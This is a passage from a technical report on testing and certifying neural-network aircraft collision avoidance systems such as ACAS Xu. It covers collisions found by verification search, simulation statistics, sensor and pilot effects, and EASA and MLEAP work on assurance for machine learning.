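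6. Fly the encounter again from that starting position with the original network, which receives exact values instead of the centres of cells. If there is no NMAC this time, make the cells smaller and search again.

The two kinds of vertical motion are level flight, with both aircraft at the same altitude, and flight in which the time until they lose vertical separation counts down to zero.

Bak and Tran prove that repeated refinement must eventually either show that the rounded controller is safe or find a collision under the original one. They wanted to prove safety, but the search found collisions under the rounded controller within a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they replayed these encounters with the original networks, the aircraft also collided.

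### Four collisions

Bak and Tran print the starting state of four collisions. The last column shows what would have happened from each state if both aircraft had flown straight, a calculation that is not in their paper.

| Case | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Separation with the system | Separation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late turn | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 309 ft | about 490 ft |
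| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 254 ft | about 4,300 ft |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 498 ft | about 56,000 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 471 ft | about 75 ft |

For the fast ownship, the distances are those at the moment the aircraft lose vertical separation. The other three cases are in level flight, and their distances are those at closest approach.

In the late-turn case, the network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the ownship was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest either extending the system's range, which would probably mean retraining the networks, or adding an instruction not to turn.

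The tail chase is more worrying. The intruder approached from behind and to the left, on a path that would have crossed well behind the ownship. The network turned the ownship right for 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees and into the intruder's path.

Bak and Tran identify the tail chase as a collision caused by the system, and by the calculation above, the system also caused the collision in the fast-ownship case. If the aircraft had flown straight, they would have passed each other after 39 seconds, while still vertically separated, and would have been more than 10 miles apart when they lost vertical separation at 75 seconds. Instead, the network turned the ownship right for over a minute. Bak and Tran think the ownship could have avoided the collision if it had stopped turning right a few seconds before the end. The final separation was only 1.5 feet inside the NMAC limit, so a small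 change in the starting state might have prevented the NMAC. The tail chase ended much further inside the limit.

In the slow-intruder case, the aircraft were already on a collision course, and the network turned the ownship left for 86 seconds. By then the intruder was almost directly behind it. The network takes the angle to the intruder as an input between −180 and 180 degrees. In one second this input jumped from −179.3 to 179.4, although the intruder's direction had changed by only 1.3 degrees. The network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and the NMAC followed 16 seconds later.

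Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause. The angles −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction, but nothing in the network's structure forces it to give similar advice at both. However, the intruder had also crossed behind the ownship, which could be a good reason to turn the other way. Running the original table on the same encounter would help distinguish the two explanations. The paper reports no such run for any of the four cases, so it does not show whether compression introduced the failures or the table already had them.

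### What random sampling found

Bak and Tran compared their search with random simulation under the same ideal conditions. They drew starting angles and speeds uniformly from the system's whole operating range, with the intruder just outside detection range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations in level flight and another 100 with the time to loss of vertical separation counting down.

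| | Level flight | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average NMACs per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Approximate rate | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| Fastest ownship in any NMAC, random simulation | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in an NMAC, backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

In level flight, almost any batch of this size would show that the system can fail. With changing vertical separation, the aircraft must also come together just as they lose that separation, so about 93% of batches would contain no NMAC. A developer who ran one such batch would probably conclude that there was no problem. The zero-failure bound would still be correct, because it only caps the rate at 2 in a million, about 40 times the rate that Bak and Tran measured.

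Even in level flight, the random simulations found only some kinds of collision. In the NMACs they found, the ownship was usually slow, averaging 133 feet per second, and the intruder was fast, averaging 998. (The paper's text has this the wrong way round, but its figures are clear.) About 95 million of the 150 million level-flight runs had an ownship faster than 500 feet per second, and none of those ended in an NMAC. Under this uniform distribution, the failure rate for faster ownships is therefore below about 3 in 100 million. The backward search still found a level-flight collision with the ownship at 882 feet per second, because it follows every path back from an NMAC, however unlikely the starting state is to be drawn at random.

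Bak and Tran also give 927.6 feet per second as the lowest intruder speed in the random level-flight NMACs, compared with 390 in their own example. That minimum is inconsistent with their other statistics. Speeds between 927.6 and 1,200 with an average of 998 can have a standard deviation of at most about 119, but the paper reports 147.5. The comparison of ownship speeds does not have this problem.

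### How much these collisions matter

None of these rates measures operational risk, because real traffic is not spread evenly over every speed and angle. Three of the four published collisions involve an intruder flying at 750 miles per hour or more. *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues) describes 780 miles per hour as much faster than a commercial aircraft would typically fly, and gives the speed of sound at 30,000 feet as 678 miles per hour. A slow drone will rarely meet a supersonic aircraft at its own altitude, so these three collisions may contribute almost nothing to the overall risk.

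The fourth collision is harder to dismiss on those grounds. The intruder flies at about 266 miles per hour and the ownship at 76, ordinary speeds for an aeroplane and a slow drone. It may still be extremely rare, because it could depend on a narrow range of starting positions, and one example does not show how wide that range is.

Sampling from the 2008 Lincoln Laboratory model could not have tested the networks against the three fast intruders, because they exceed the model's limit of 600 knots. The designers trained the networks for intruders flying at up to 1,200 feet per second (about 710 knots), so a sample from the model provides no evidence about the top of that range. Leaving out such fast aircraft does no harm if they really are absent from the traffic.

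The fact that collisions are rare also does not answer the objection that the system causes some of them. Based on geometry alone, about 0.26% of the intruders in Bak and Tran's level-flight simulations would pass within 500 feet if nobody manoeuvred. That is about 3,900 potential NMACs per batch, or perhaps 3,000 if the simulator checks the distance only once a second. With the system, 17 remained, so the risk ratio would be around 0.5%. The controller is excellent by that measure, but it can still turn a drone into the path of an aircraft that would have missed it by 4,300 feet.

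Developers who already simulate each encounter with and without the system can measure this problem without new simulations. They can count the NMACs that occur only with the system and report them separately from those it fails to prevent. The 2016 and 2018 papers report only the total with each controller, so readers cannot tell how many of the remaining NMACs the networks caused. Separate counts would still miss failures as rare as the fast-ownship collision, so developers would also need a directed search.

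### What researchers have proved safe

The failures mostly involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Using smaller cells, they checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to an NMAC. But few drones fly at 590 knots or more, and the guarantee does not hold at slightly lower speeds, as the collision at 964 feet per second shows.

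The proof applies to the controller with rounded inputs, not to the original networks, and makes the same assumptions as the search. These assumptions weaken a proof of safety much more than they weaken a counterexample, because a collision under ideal conditions still shows that the advice itself can be bad, but the proof does not show how the system would handle an intruder that turns.

The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two fast aircraft can approach each other at more than 2,000 feet per second, so they can cross the 1,000-foot-wide NMAC zone between two checks. In the late-turn case without the system, for example, the aircraft would be within 500 feet of each other for only about a seventh of a second. Bak and Tran say standard methods could extend their analysis to the time between checks.

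Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, including Bak and Tran, had earlier verified ten hand-picked encounters and found every one safe. One was a tail chase, with the intruder flying at 900 feet per second directly behind the ownship, which was flying at 463. They allowed for some uncertainty in the ownship's starting position but kept the speeds fixed. Bak and Tran's later tail chase had a slower ownship, a faster intruder and a slightly different angle, and it ended in an NMAC. A tester who treated "tail chase" as one kind of situation and relied on the uniformity premise would have marked this second encounter as safe. The ten encounters also involved only level flight, which uses 5 of the 45 networks.

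Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) obtained stronger guarantees for simpler systems in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They worked forwards instead of backwards. They divided the state space into cells and used a verification program to determine every advisory the network could issue in each cell. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach in the next second, and repeated the calculation until the set of reachable cells either included an NMAC or stopped changing.

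This method overestimates what the aircraft can do, so if it finds no NMAC, the original network is safe under the stated assumptions, with no need for rounding. If it finds one, the overestimate may be the cause. Bak and Tran's method is better at finding real collisions because it follows the rounded controller exactly and then checks the result on the original network.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved that HCAS, the open-source turning system, keeps the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart when the ownship flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. The network checks alone took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran later used their backward search on the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds and proved the rounded version safe in about a minute.

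The HCAS proof allowed for little imprecision in how the aircraft flew. Allowing slightly different turn rates made an NMAC reachable, and the researchers had to retrain the networks to alert more often before they could prove safety with a turn-rate error of 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or with position errors of up to 5%.

In VCAS, the version that issues climbs and descents, if the pilot took three seconds to respond, the network could keep reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction. Limiting the network to one reversal made the system provably safe again, as long as the intruder stayed level.

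In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the forward method to 50 prototype networks for the small-drone version of ACAS X. They first checked whether the networks gave the correct advice throughout regions where the table always gives the same advice. In a sample of these regions, the typical network was correct in over 99.7% of the volume, but the worst was correct in only 67%.

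Those errors did not necessarily lead to collisions. With the ownship at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142, a first attempt with 6.9 million cells was inconclusive, but a finer one with 34.6 million cells proved the networks safe. Irfan and colleagues also applied the method to the original table. They could guarantee the separations below at the moment the aircraft lost vertical separation.

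| Allowed error in turn rate | Networks | Table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 ft | 781 ft |
| 0.1 degrees per second | 819 ft | 410 ft |
| 0.2 degrees per second | 475 ft | 280 ft |

An NMAC requires a separation below 500 feet, so the method proves the networks safe for the first two rows and the table only for the first. The figures below 500 feet do not show that either system would let the aircraft collide, because the method overestimates how close they can get. The comparison covers only one pair of speeds, at which the networks were at least as easy to prove safe as the table.

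These networks and those in the HCAS proof receive the intruder's position as distances ahead and to the side. The researchers chose this format because it made the calculations more precise. It also removes the jump from −180 to 180 degrees in the angle to the intruder when it passes directly behind, though the relative heading of the two aircraft can still jump.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also describe the situations behind the ten open-loop properties that the 2026 verification competition still uses. Under one property, the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and approaching head-on at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. They would meet in less than a second, so a turn would be too late to prevent a collision.

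Bak and Tran point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, which would make it easier to certify. The correction method that Christensen and colleagues published in 2026 already includes this rounding. If a backward search used the same grid, its proof would apply to the controller used in flight, although it would still depend on the assumptions about sensors, pilots and intruders.

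## From simulated risk to risk in operation

Simulations and proofs describe what happens once an encounter has begun. The risk of flying also depends on how often encounters begin, and on how many near mid-air collisions (NMACs) are actual collisions:

collisions per flight hour = (encounters per flight hour) × (probability of an NMAC per encounter) × (probability of a collision per NMAC).

Suppose a drone has one encounter every 50 flight hours, one encounter in 20,000 ends in an NMAC despite the controller, and one NMAC in ten is a collision. The collision rate is then 0.02 × 0.00005 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or one collision every 10 million flight hours. An error in any factor changes the result in the same proportion. If the drone actually has an encounter every 25 hours, the collision rate doubles, and if all three factors are twice as high as assumed, it is eight times as high.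 Independent errors partly cancel, so three typical errors of a factor of 2 combine into a typical error of a factor of about 3.3. Running more simulations improves only the estimate of how often an encounter ends in an NMAC.

The first two factors must also use the same definition of an encounter. A looser definition counts more encounters per hour, but a smaller fraction of them end in an NMAC. These changes cancel in the product if both factors come from the same data, but the product can be badly wrong if they don't.

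Katz and colleagues put the third factor below 0.1, but it depends on the size of the aircraft. In a simplified example, two aircraft approach head-on, each a solid box 110 feet wide and 40 feet tall, and the distances between their centers as they pass are spread evenly up to the NMAC limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They collide if their centers pass within 110 feet horizontally and 40 feet vertically. The probability of this is 110/500 × 40/100, or about 0.09. For two light aircraft 36 feet wide and 9 feet tall, it is about 0.006. The controller also affects this factor. If it nearly succeeds in separating the aircraft, many of the remaining NMACs will be close to the 500-foot limit, where the aircraft don't touch.

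Published figures for TCAS allow a rough check. The 2009 study of version 7.1 used one encounter every 61 flight hours, an NMAC probability of 0.0031 without TCAS, and a risk ratio of 1.59% when both pilots respond. With 0.1 as the third factor, this gives one collision every 12 million flight hours. According to Katz and colleagues, the actual rate is about one every 650 million hours for jet airliners worldwide and one every 4 million for general aviation in the United States. The calculated rate falls between the two, which is plausible for a model that mixes both kinds of aircraft, but it is about 50 times the airliner rate. An absolute rate can therefore be far off for a particular type of aircraft. The risk ratio is more robust because the encounter rate cancels out, but it still depends on how well the simulator represents sensors and people.

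### Sensor errors that change the advice

Safety studies have usually simulated each encounter once with perfect altimeters and then added a random altitude error to the final vertical separation. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* shows that this can miss the effect of sensor errors on the system's instructions to pilots. In one simulated encounter, both aircraft were descending and only one pilot obeyed ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X that will replace TCAS. With perfect sensors, the system told this pilot to keep descending, then five seconds later to climb, and the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart vertically. In a run with sensor errors, it told the pilot to descend faster instead, and the encounter ended in an NMAC.

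The combined altimeter error of the two aircraft has a standard deviation of about 76 feet. Reducing a separation of 1,376 feet to less than 100 would take an error of about 17 standard deviations, so adding errors afterwards would never have revealed this NMAC. The small errors led to it by changing the advice.

Stroeve, who works at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), compared the two methods on four sets of 50,000 encounters. The table shows how much higher the estimated NMAC probability was when the simulation included the altimeter errors from the start:

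| Type of encounter | Increase for TCAS | Increase for ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical rate | 8.0% | 20% |
| Turns and changes in vertical rate | 5.8% | 10% |

A 63% error in the middle factor would raise the invented drone's collision rate from 1 to 1.63 per 10 million hours. But sensor errors added very little absolute risk when the aircraft only turned, so the 63% is a large increase on a small number. Every encounter in these sets was also on course for an NMAC at the same altitude, and the sets don't show how common each type is in real traffic.

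Stroeve suggests that the increases may be larger with ACAS Xa because its designers tuned it in simulations that added altimeter errors afterwards. The system may therefore have become less robust to errors that those simulations left out. If so, running new encounters through the same simulator would not reveal the problem. The comparison doesn't rule out other differences between the two systems as the cause.

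### Pilots who respond late or not at all

Most simulations use a standard pilot defined by the International Civil Aviation Organization. This pilot responds with a fixed acceleration, starting five seconds after the first advisory and 2.5 seconds after each later one. Real pilots vary much more. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, cite a study of US radar data in which pilots complied with 41% of advisories to climb and 59% of those to descend. A pilot counted as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds.

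The risk ratios for TCAS version 7.1, 1.59% when both pilots respond and 9.61% when one does not, show how much this could matter. If neither responds, TCAS has no effect and the ratio is 100%. TCAS tells one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, so if the two pilots decide independently, the combined ratios are:

| Probability that each pilot responds | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% |
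| 90% | 4.0% |
| 41% for the climb, 59% for the descent | 30% |

Even at 90% compliance, the remaining risk is two and a half times what it is at perfect compliance. A quarter of this remaining risk comes from the 1% of encounters in which neither pilot responds. Stroeve notes that the usual correction for pilots who ignore advisories leaves these encounters out.

The 30% is probably far too high for dangerous encounters. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet in altitude, and another 12% came on approaches to parallel runways. Pilots may ignore an advisory because they can see that the other aircraft is no threat. The collision rate depends on how often they respond in the few encounters that are dangerous, and an average over all advisories doesn't show that.

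Londner and Moss used 80,955 recorded encounters to build a Bayesian network that predicts pilot compliance from features of the encounter. When they applied it to safety-critical encounters in simulation, they found that standard pilot models may underestimate the collision risk. But the network can't represent late responses, because the radars measured each aircraft's position only every 4.6 seconds.

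A pilot who responds late to an instruction can cause a worse outcome than one who ignores it. In one of Stroeve's encounters, two descending aircraft passed 659 feet apart when both pilots behaved like the standard pilot, and 450 feet apart when one of them ignored the instruction. When that pilot responded slowly instead, the delay led ACAS Xa to reverse its instructions to both aircraft just as the pilot began to comply with the first one, and the encounter ended in an NMAC.

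Across the four sets, pilots generally contributed the most to the remaining risk, followed by encounter type and then sensor errors. Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, adds that pilots who do not respond make a much larger difference than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. The exact contributions depend on which of Stroeve's three pilot models is used.

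In *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, van Beek (2021) used the same NLR software to simulate the effect of making individual settings worse by a factor of two. With ACAS Xa, the NMAC probability roughly doubled when any one of three settings was made worse: the probability of responding to the first advisory, the average delay before acting, or the size of the altimeter bias. TCAS was generally less sensitive. The effects were not additive, and the NMAC probability fell when all the delay settings were made worse together. Van Beek does not explain why.

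Assumptions about how pilots respond also affect comparisons between systems. In the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, the safety benefit of ACAS Xa over TCAS was 16% to 24% when pilots followed their advisories and about 47% when one pilot did not. A drone that automatically flies the advised manoeuvre removes one pilot from the calculation, but the intruder may still have a pilot.

### Traffic and equipment that have changed

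An encounter model describes traffic during the months when its data were recorded. Katz and colleagues write that the design of TCAS depended on assumptions about aircraft performance and traffic density that suited the 1990s. As traffic grew denser, the system issued more unnecessary alerts, especially around busy airports.

Denser traffic also raises the encounter rate, the first factor in the risk calculation. If the number of aircraft in the same airspace doubles and nothing else changes, each aircraft has twice as many encounters per hour. The fleet also flies twice as many hours, so collisions per year quadruple, while the risk ratio stays the same.

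New equipment can also change the risk ratio. TCAS version 7.1 had a risk ratio of 12.29% against intruders without TCAS and 1.59% against equipped ones. With 90% of intruders equipped and all pilots responding, the average is 2.7%. If drones without TCAS join the traffic and the equipped share falls to 60%, the average rises to 5.9%, assuming that all intruders are equally dangerous without avoidance.

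Testers can correct for a change like this by reweighting the old runs, but they need new runs if aircraft start to behave in ways the old encounters do not contain. For example, testers cannot represent aircraft that can hover or change speed quickly by giving more weight to recorded aeroplanes.

### Several intruders at once

Encounter models usually generate pairs of aircraft. Londner and Moss excluded encounters with three or more aircraft, which made up about 0.3% of the encounters with an advisory in the US radar recordings they used. Such encounters can still matter if the controller handles them badly. Suppose they make up 0.3% of the invented drone's encounters and are 100 times as likely to end in an NMAC as the others. They would then add 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to the NMAC probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, an increase of 30%. If traffic density doubles, an aircraft meets two others at once about four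 times as often per hour.

ACAS X handles several intruders by scoring every action against each intruder separately. It then takes the worst score for each action and chooses the action whose worst score is highest. In this invented example, one intruder is on the left and one is on the right:

| Action | Score against left intruder | Score against right intruder | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
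| Turn left | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Turn right | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| No turn | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The system flies straight on. This is a reasonable compromise, but each score is calculated as if only one intruder were present, so it can depend on a later manoeuvre that the other intruder would block. Adaptive stress testing found a related failure, involving three aircraft, in early versions of ACAS X.

Neural networks could have an additional problem when there are several intruders. The ACAS Xu networks were trained with extra weight on ranking the best action first, and a network can rank the actions correctly for each intruder even if its scores are inaccurate. Combining scores from several intruders uses their actual values, so inaccurate scores could lead to the wrong action, which tests with only two aircraft would not reveal.

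### Cameras and rendered images

The ACAS Xu networks receive numbers such as distance and speed, so a simulator only has to add realistic errors to them. A network that detects other aircraft in camera images is harder to test, because the simulator must generate the images the camera would produce.

In *AVOIDDS*, Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) used a commercial flight simulator to render 72,000 images of other aircraft in six types of cloud cover around four US airports. They trained one network on 64,800 images from the full range of conditions, and a second on 6,944 images from good weather around Palo Alto, all before 3 p.m. They then tested both in 8,640 closed-loop encounters, each of which would have been an NMAC without avoidance.

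| Encounters ending in an NMAC | Trained on all conditions | Trained on good weather in Palo Alto |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14.3% | 16.5% |
| Around Palo Alto | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| Around Reno | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Late afternoon | 14.9% | 18.1% |

The second network had 15% more NMACs overall, and the gap was larger in places and at times of day missing from its training. It was also trained on far fewer images, which may explain some of the difference, since it did worse around Palo Alto too.

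Both networks received only rendered images, so the experiment does not show how either would perform with a real camera. Smyers and colleagues write that the gap between simulation and reality needs further investigation. The simulated task was also easier than it might be in flight, because once the network had detected an intruder, the controller received the intruder's position from the simulator and did not have to estimate it from the image.

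Making the images look more realistic may not make the risk estimate more accurate. In the *AVOIDDS* tests, the networks detected Boeing 737s more reliably than two smaller types of aircraft, but encounters with 737s did not have the fewest NMACs. Corso and colleagues explain why the direction of an error can matter more than its size, using the simpler example of a controller that keeps a pendulum upright using camera images. If the network overestimates how far the pendulum is leaning, the controller still pushes it back, but if the network underestimates the lean by the same amount, the controller may do nothing and let the pendulum fall.

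It would therefore be useful to compare the network's errors on real and rendered images of the same situations. Testers could then put the errors from the real images into the closed-loop simulation and see how many more NMACs they cause.

### How a new controller changes the traffic

A new controller changes h(e), the chance that encounter e ends in an NMAC. It can also change p(e), how often that encounter occurs, because people adapt to it. The total change in risk per encounter is

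Σ p_old(e) · [h_new(e) − h_old(e)] + Σ [p_new(e) − p_old(e)] · h_new(e).

A test on recorded traffic measures only the first sum, but the number of encounters per hour can change too. Suppose a new controller reduces the NMAC probability per encounter by 20%, and airspace planners respond by letting aircraft fly closer together, which produces 30% more encounters. The NMAC rate per hour is then 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times the old one, despite the improvement measured in simulation.

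Smith (2013), in an MIT thesis, reports that TCAS alerts so often during approaches to some closely spaced parallel runways that pilots often switch off its advisories. A simulation that assumes the advisories are on would therefore overestimate the protection TCAS provides during those approaches.

The effect could also be favourable. The European validation report found that ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer advisories than TCAS. Pilots who receive fewer unnecessary advisories may follow more of them, so compliance rates measured with TCAS might underestimate compliance with ACAS Xa. Nobody can measure this until pilots have used the new system for some time.

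Air traffic controllers also react to alerts. Katz and colleagues explain that once a pilot reports following an advisory, the air traffic controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions to separate it from others. A system that alerts earlier or more often therefore changes when or how often controllers stop giving these instructions, but recorded traffic reflects only the old system's alerts.

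The intruder may also carry the new system. Stroeve simulated two drones flying at the same speed on paths converging at 45 degrees, with ACAS Xu advising their remote pilots how to stay well clear of each other. These simulations used the official lookup tables, not neural networks. When one pilot followed the guidance with a 12-second delay and kept trying to return to the planned route, the drone never got past the other, which Stroeve calls a livelock. When both pilots followed the guidance, the drones forced each other off course and neither reached its destination.

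The drones did not collide, but they stayed near each other for much longer than planned. Stroeve's runs lasted ten minutes. The 2008 Lincoln Laboratory model generates 50-second encounters, which would have been too short to show the problem. Recorded traffic would not have shown it either, because no intruder in the recordings was following ACAS Xu.

Recordings made after deployment would include such interactions. But they would show traffic that has adapted to the current controller, so the same problem would arise with the next version.

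### What real flying adds

The developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, using only geometries that would keep the aircraft safely apart throughout. According to Katz and colleagues, the results helped the developers correct their simulation tools and revealed several performance problems. In the operational evaluation that followed, ACAS Xa flew in ordinary traffic across the United States for nine months. This evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts, which warn pilots of nearby aircraft without advising a manoeuvre, and to adjustments in the tracking software.

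These tests were far too small to measure a rare failure rate. Even if the 279 encounters had been a random sample of traffic, finding no NMAC would only show that the rate was below 3/279, or about 1.1%. Confirming the invented drone's rate of one NMAC in 20,000 encounters would take at least 60,000 encounters without an NMAC. The test team also chose the encounters for their safety, so the absence of NMACs is almost no evidence about dangerous encounters.

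The same flights can correct a simulator because they measure quantities that occur on every flight. If pilots' response delays have a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, the average of 279 measurements has a standard error of about 0.09 seconds. If the simulator assumed an average delay of five seconds and the true average was six, a few dozen flights would reveal the error. Tracking errors are even easier to measure because each flight provides a new value every second.

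The corrected simulator can still be accurate for typical encounters and wrong about the unusual ones that cause most of the risk. If one pilot in 1,000 responds extremely late, a test with 279 responses has only a 24% chance of including such a case. Pilots in a test also know that an encounter is coming, so they may respond faster than pilots on an ordinary flight.

Monitoring in service provides much more data. TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast a message whenever they issue an advisory, and Londner and Moss report that 21 US radars recorded more than 550,000 encounters with advisories from 2008 onwards. Such records showed where TCAS alerted unnecessarily, and the designers of ACAS X used them to reduce those alerts. However, the records are too coarse to measure response delays, even though van Beek found that the average delay is one of the settings that most affect the NMAC probability.

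Collisions are so rare that even worldwide flying provides evidence about their rate slowly. Jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year. Showing with 95% confidence that a new system keeps the collision rate below one in 650 million hours would take 1.95 billion hours without a collision, or 26 years of flying by the entire fleet. By then, the traffic and the software would have changed many times.

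Records of advisories also miss encounters in which a system should have acted but did not. On 29 January 2025, in an accident that involved no learned controller, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* explains that the airliner's TCAS worked as designed but issued no advisory to manoeuvre because of its altitude limits. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system.

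*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's investigation report, lists gaps in both aircraft's collision avoidance technology among the safety issues. It also criticises the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army for lacking the proactive data sharing and safety analysis that could have identified the collision risk. It does not list a mismatch between real encounters and those used to test TCAS, so the accident is not evidence of one.

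A good risk ratio can leave out part of the operational risk. Suppose 5% of the near mid-air collisions an aircraft would have without avoidance happen at altitudes where the system gives no advisories, and the risk ratio at all other altitudes is 1.6%. The overall ratio is then 0.95 × 1.6% + 5%, or about 6.5%. No controller could reduce it below 5% unless the system also gave advisories at those altitudes.

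## How the case is made to regulators

Aviation authorities do not ask every manufacturer to prove separately that its collision avoidance logic is safe. Committees examine that evidence once, while they write a standard for all manufacturers to follow. Katz and colleagues describe the process for TCAS and ACAS X:

1. The design team simulates the system on encounters from shared models. It regularly reports the results to committees at RTCA and at EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart. The members include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers.
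2. Other organisations often evaluate the system themselves, and the committees discuss their results too.
3. Once the members reach a consensus, RTCA and EUROCAE publish Minimum Operational Performance Standards, usually jointly. These specify the system's goals, operating environment, required performance and tests. They also contain the logic itself, as pseudocode for TCAS and as program code for ACAS X.
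4. Authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) turn the standards into instructions for manufacturers. Each manufacturer then shows that its equipment complies and is safe to install on a particular type of aircraft.

The simulated encounters are therefore evidence for the shared logic, and a manufacturer that implements that logic correctly can rely on them. A manufacturer that replaces the table with a neural network could try to show that the network gives the same advice as the table, as Christensen and colleagues did at the grid points of two research systems. Otherwise, the manufacturer would need a new safety case. Katz and colleagues expect that certifying systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes.

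Besides the risk ratio, the committees consider how often a system alerts in harmless encounters, reverses its advice, or sends aircraft through each other's altitude, because pilots may stop trusting a system that does these things too often. No simulation can determine how many extra alerts are worth one fewer near mid-air collision (NMAC). Katz and colleagues mention methods for inferring the balance that regulators, vendors and pilots' associations want.

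### What the committees measure and what they agree on

Experts also make many of the choices behind the claim that the test encounters are representative:

| Part of the case | What measurement provides | What experts decide |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies for existing traffic | Radar recordings | Which recorded pairs count as encounters, and which to leave out |
| Frequencies for new aircraft | Little or no data | Plausible routes, heights and manoeuvres |
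| Pilots | Compliance rates from radar | A standard pilot who responds after five seconds |
| Failures | Number of simulated NMACs | The size of the NMAC zone |
| Acceptance | Risk ratio and alert rates | How low these must be |

Committee members who use the same encounter model can compare results directly, but any errors in the model affect all their results. An independent team that runs the same encounters can find errors in the simulator or the arithmetic, but it needs another model or new recordings to test whether the encounters are representative. The choice of model can change the results a great deal. For TCAS against an unequipped intruder, a European model gave a risk ratio nearly twice the American one.

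The committee cannot calculate a margin of error from expert agreement about how air taxis will fly, because agreement has no sample size, though the experts may well be right. It could ask each expert for a plausible set of encounter frequencies and reweight the simulated encounters to match each set. If the system passes with every set, the experts' disagreement does not affect the decision. If it fails with some, the committee knows which frequencies it most needs to measure.

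### What EASA asks of machine-learning components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working out what a safety case for a machine-learning component should contain. Developers of conventional aviation software trace the program back to written requirements. They can't do this for the individual parameters of a neural network, so EASA also asks for evidence about the data and the training, an approach it calls learning assurance. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describe the main elements:

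- The developer defines an operational design domain (ODD) for the component, with a range and a distribution for each variable. Subject-matter experts review it for correctness and completeness.
- The developer shows that the data are complete and representative of the conditions in that ODD.
- The developer provides evidence of generalisation, meaning that the component also performs well on data it did not see in training.

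EASA uses the term ODD only for the machine-learning component, and calls the whole system's operating conditions its operational domain. For an avoidance system, the operational domain might include the altitudes at which the aircraft flies, while the network's ODD includes only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. The ODD can also be wider than the operational domain, because training on a wider range of data may make the network more stable.

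Evidence that a network generalises depends on evidence about its data. Werner and colleagues explain that a claim about generalisation holds only if the new data come from the same distribution as the original data. A network could therefore pass every test on held-out data and still perform badly in service if the training and test data both contain too few turning intruders.

EASA sets these objectives but does not prescribe how to meet them. It commissioned a research project, funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme, to find methods.

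### What the MLEAP project found

The two-year Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project brought together Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report*, published in May 2024, covers three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding aircraft damage in photographs, and ACAS Xu.

The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of a dataset. It tried assessment methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on the three aviation applications. No method isolated even a subset of the factors. Most of the tools were designed for other purposes, so their results were "fuzzy" and needed expert analysis. The consortium still found many of them useful for organising an assessment and dismissed only a few.

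In the ACAS Xu application, the goal was a network that completely fits the lookup tables. Completeness is unusually easy to define here because the tables list every grid point the network has to reproduce. But the tables don't show how often aircraft reach each state, so a network that disagrees with 2% of the entries could disagree much more or less often in flight, depending on where those entries are. The MLEAP Consortium similarly says that the developers of a model with 95% accuracy must also know how the 5% of cases it gets wrong are distributed.

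The consortium also tested generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a network can perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Many such bounds must allow for every network the training could have produced, so they tend to become too loose to be useful as networks grow. The bounds also rest on assumptions about the quality of the data. Two attempts to correct for unbalanced data, in which some outputs are much more common than others, did not clearly improve generalisation in the ACAS Xu network.

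MLEAP therefore gave EASA a range of partial checks, but no measurement that could replace expert judgement about representativeness.

### The rules in late 2026

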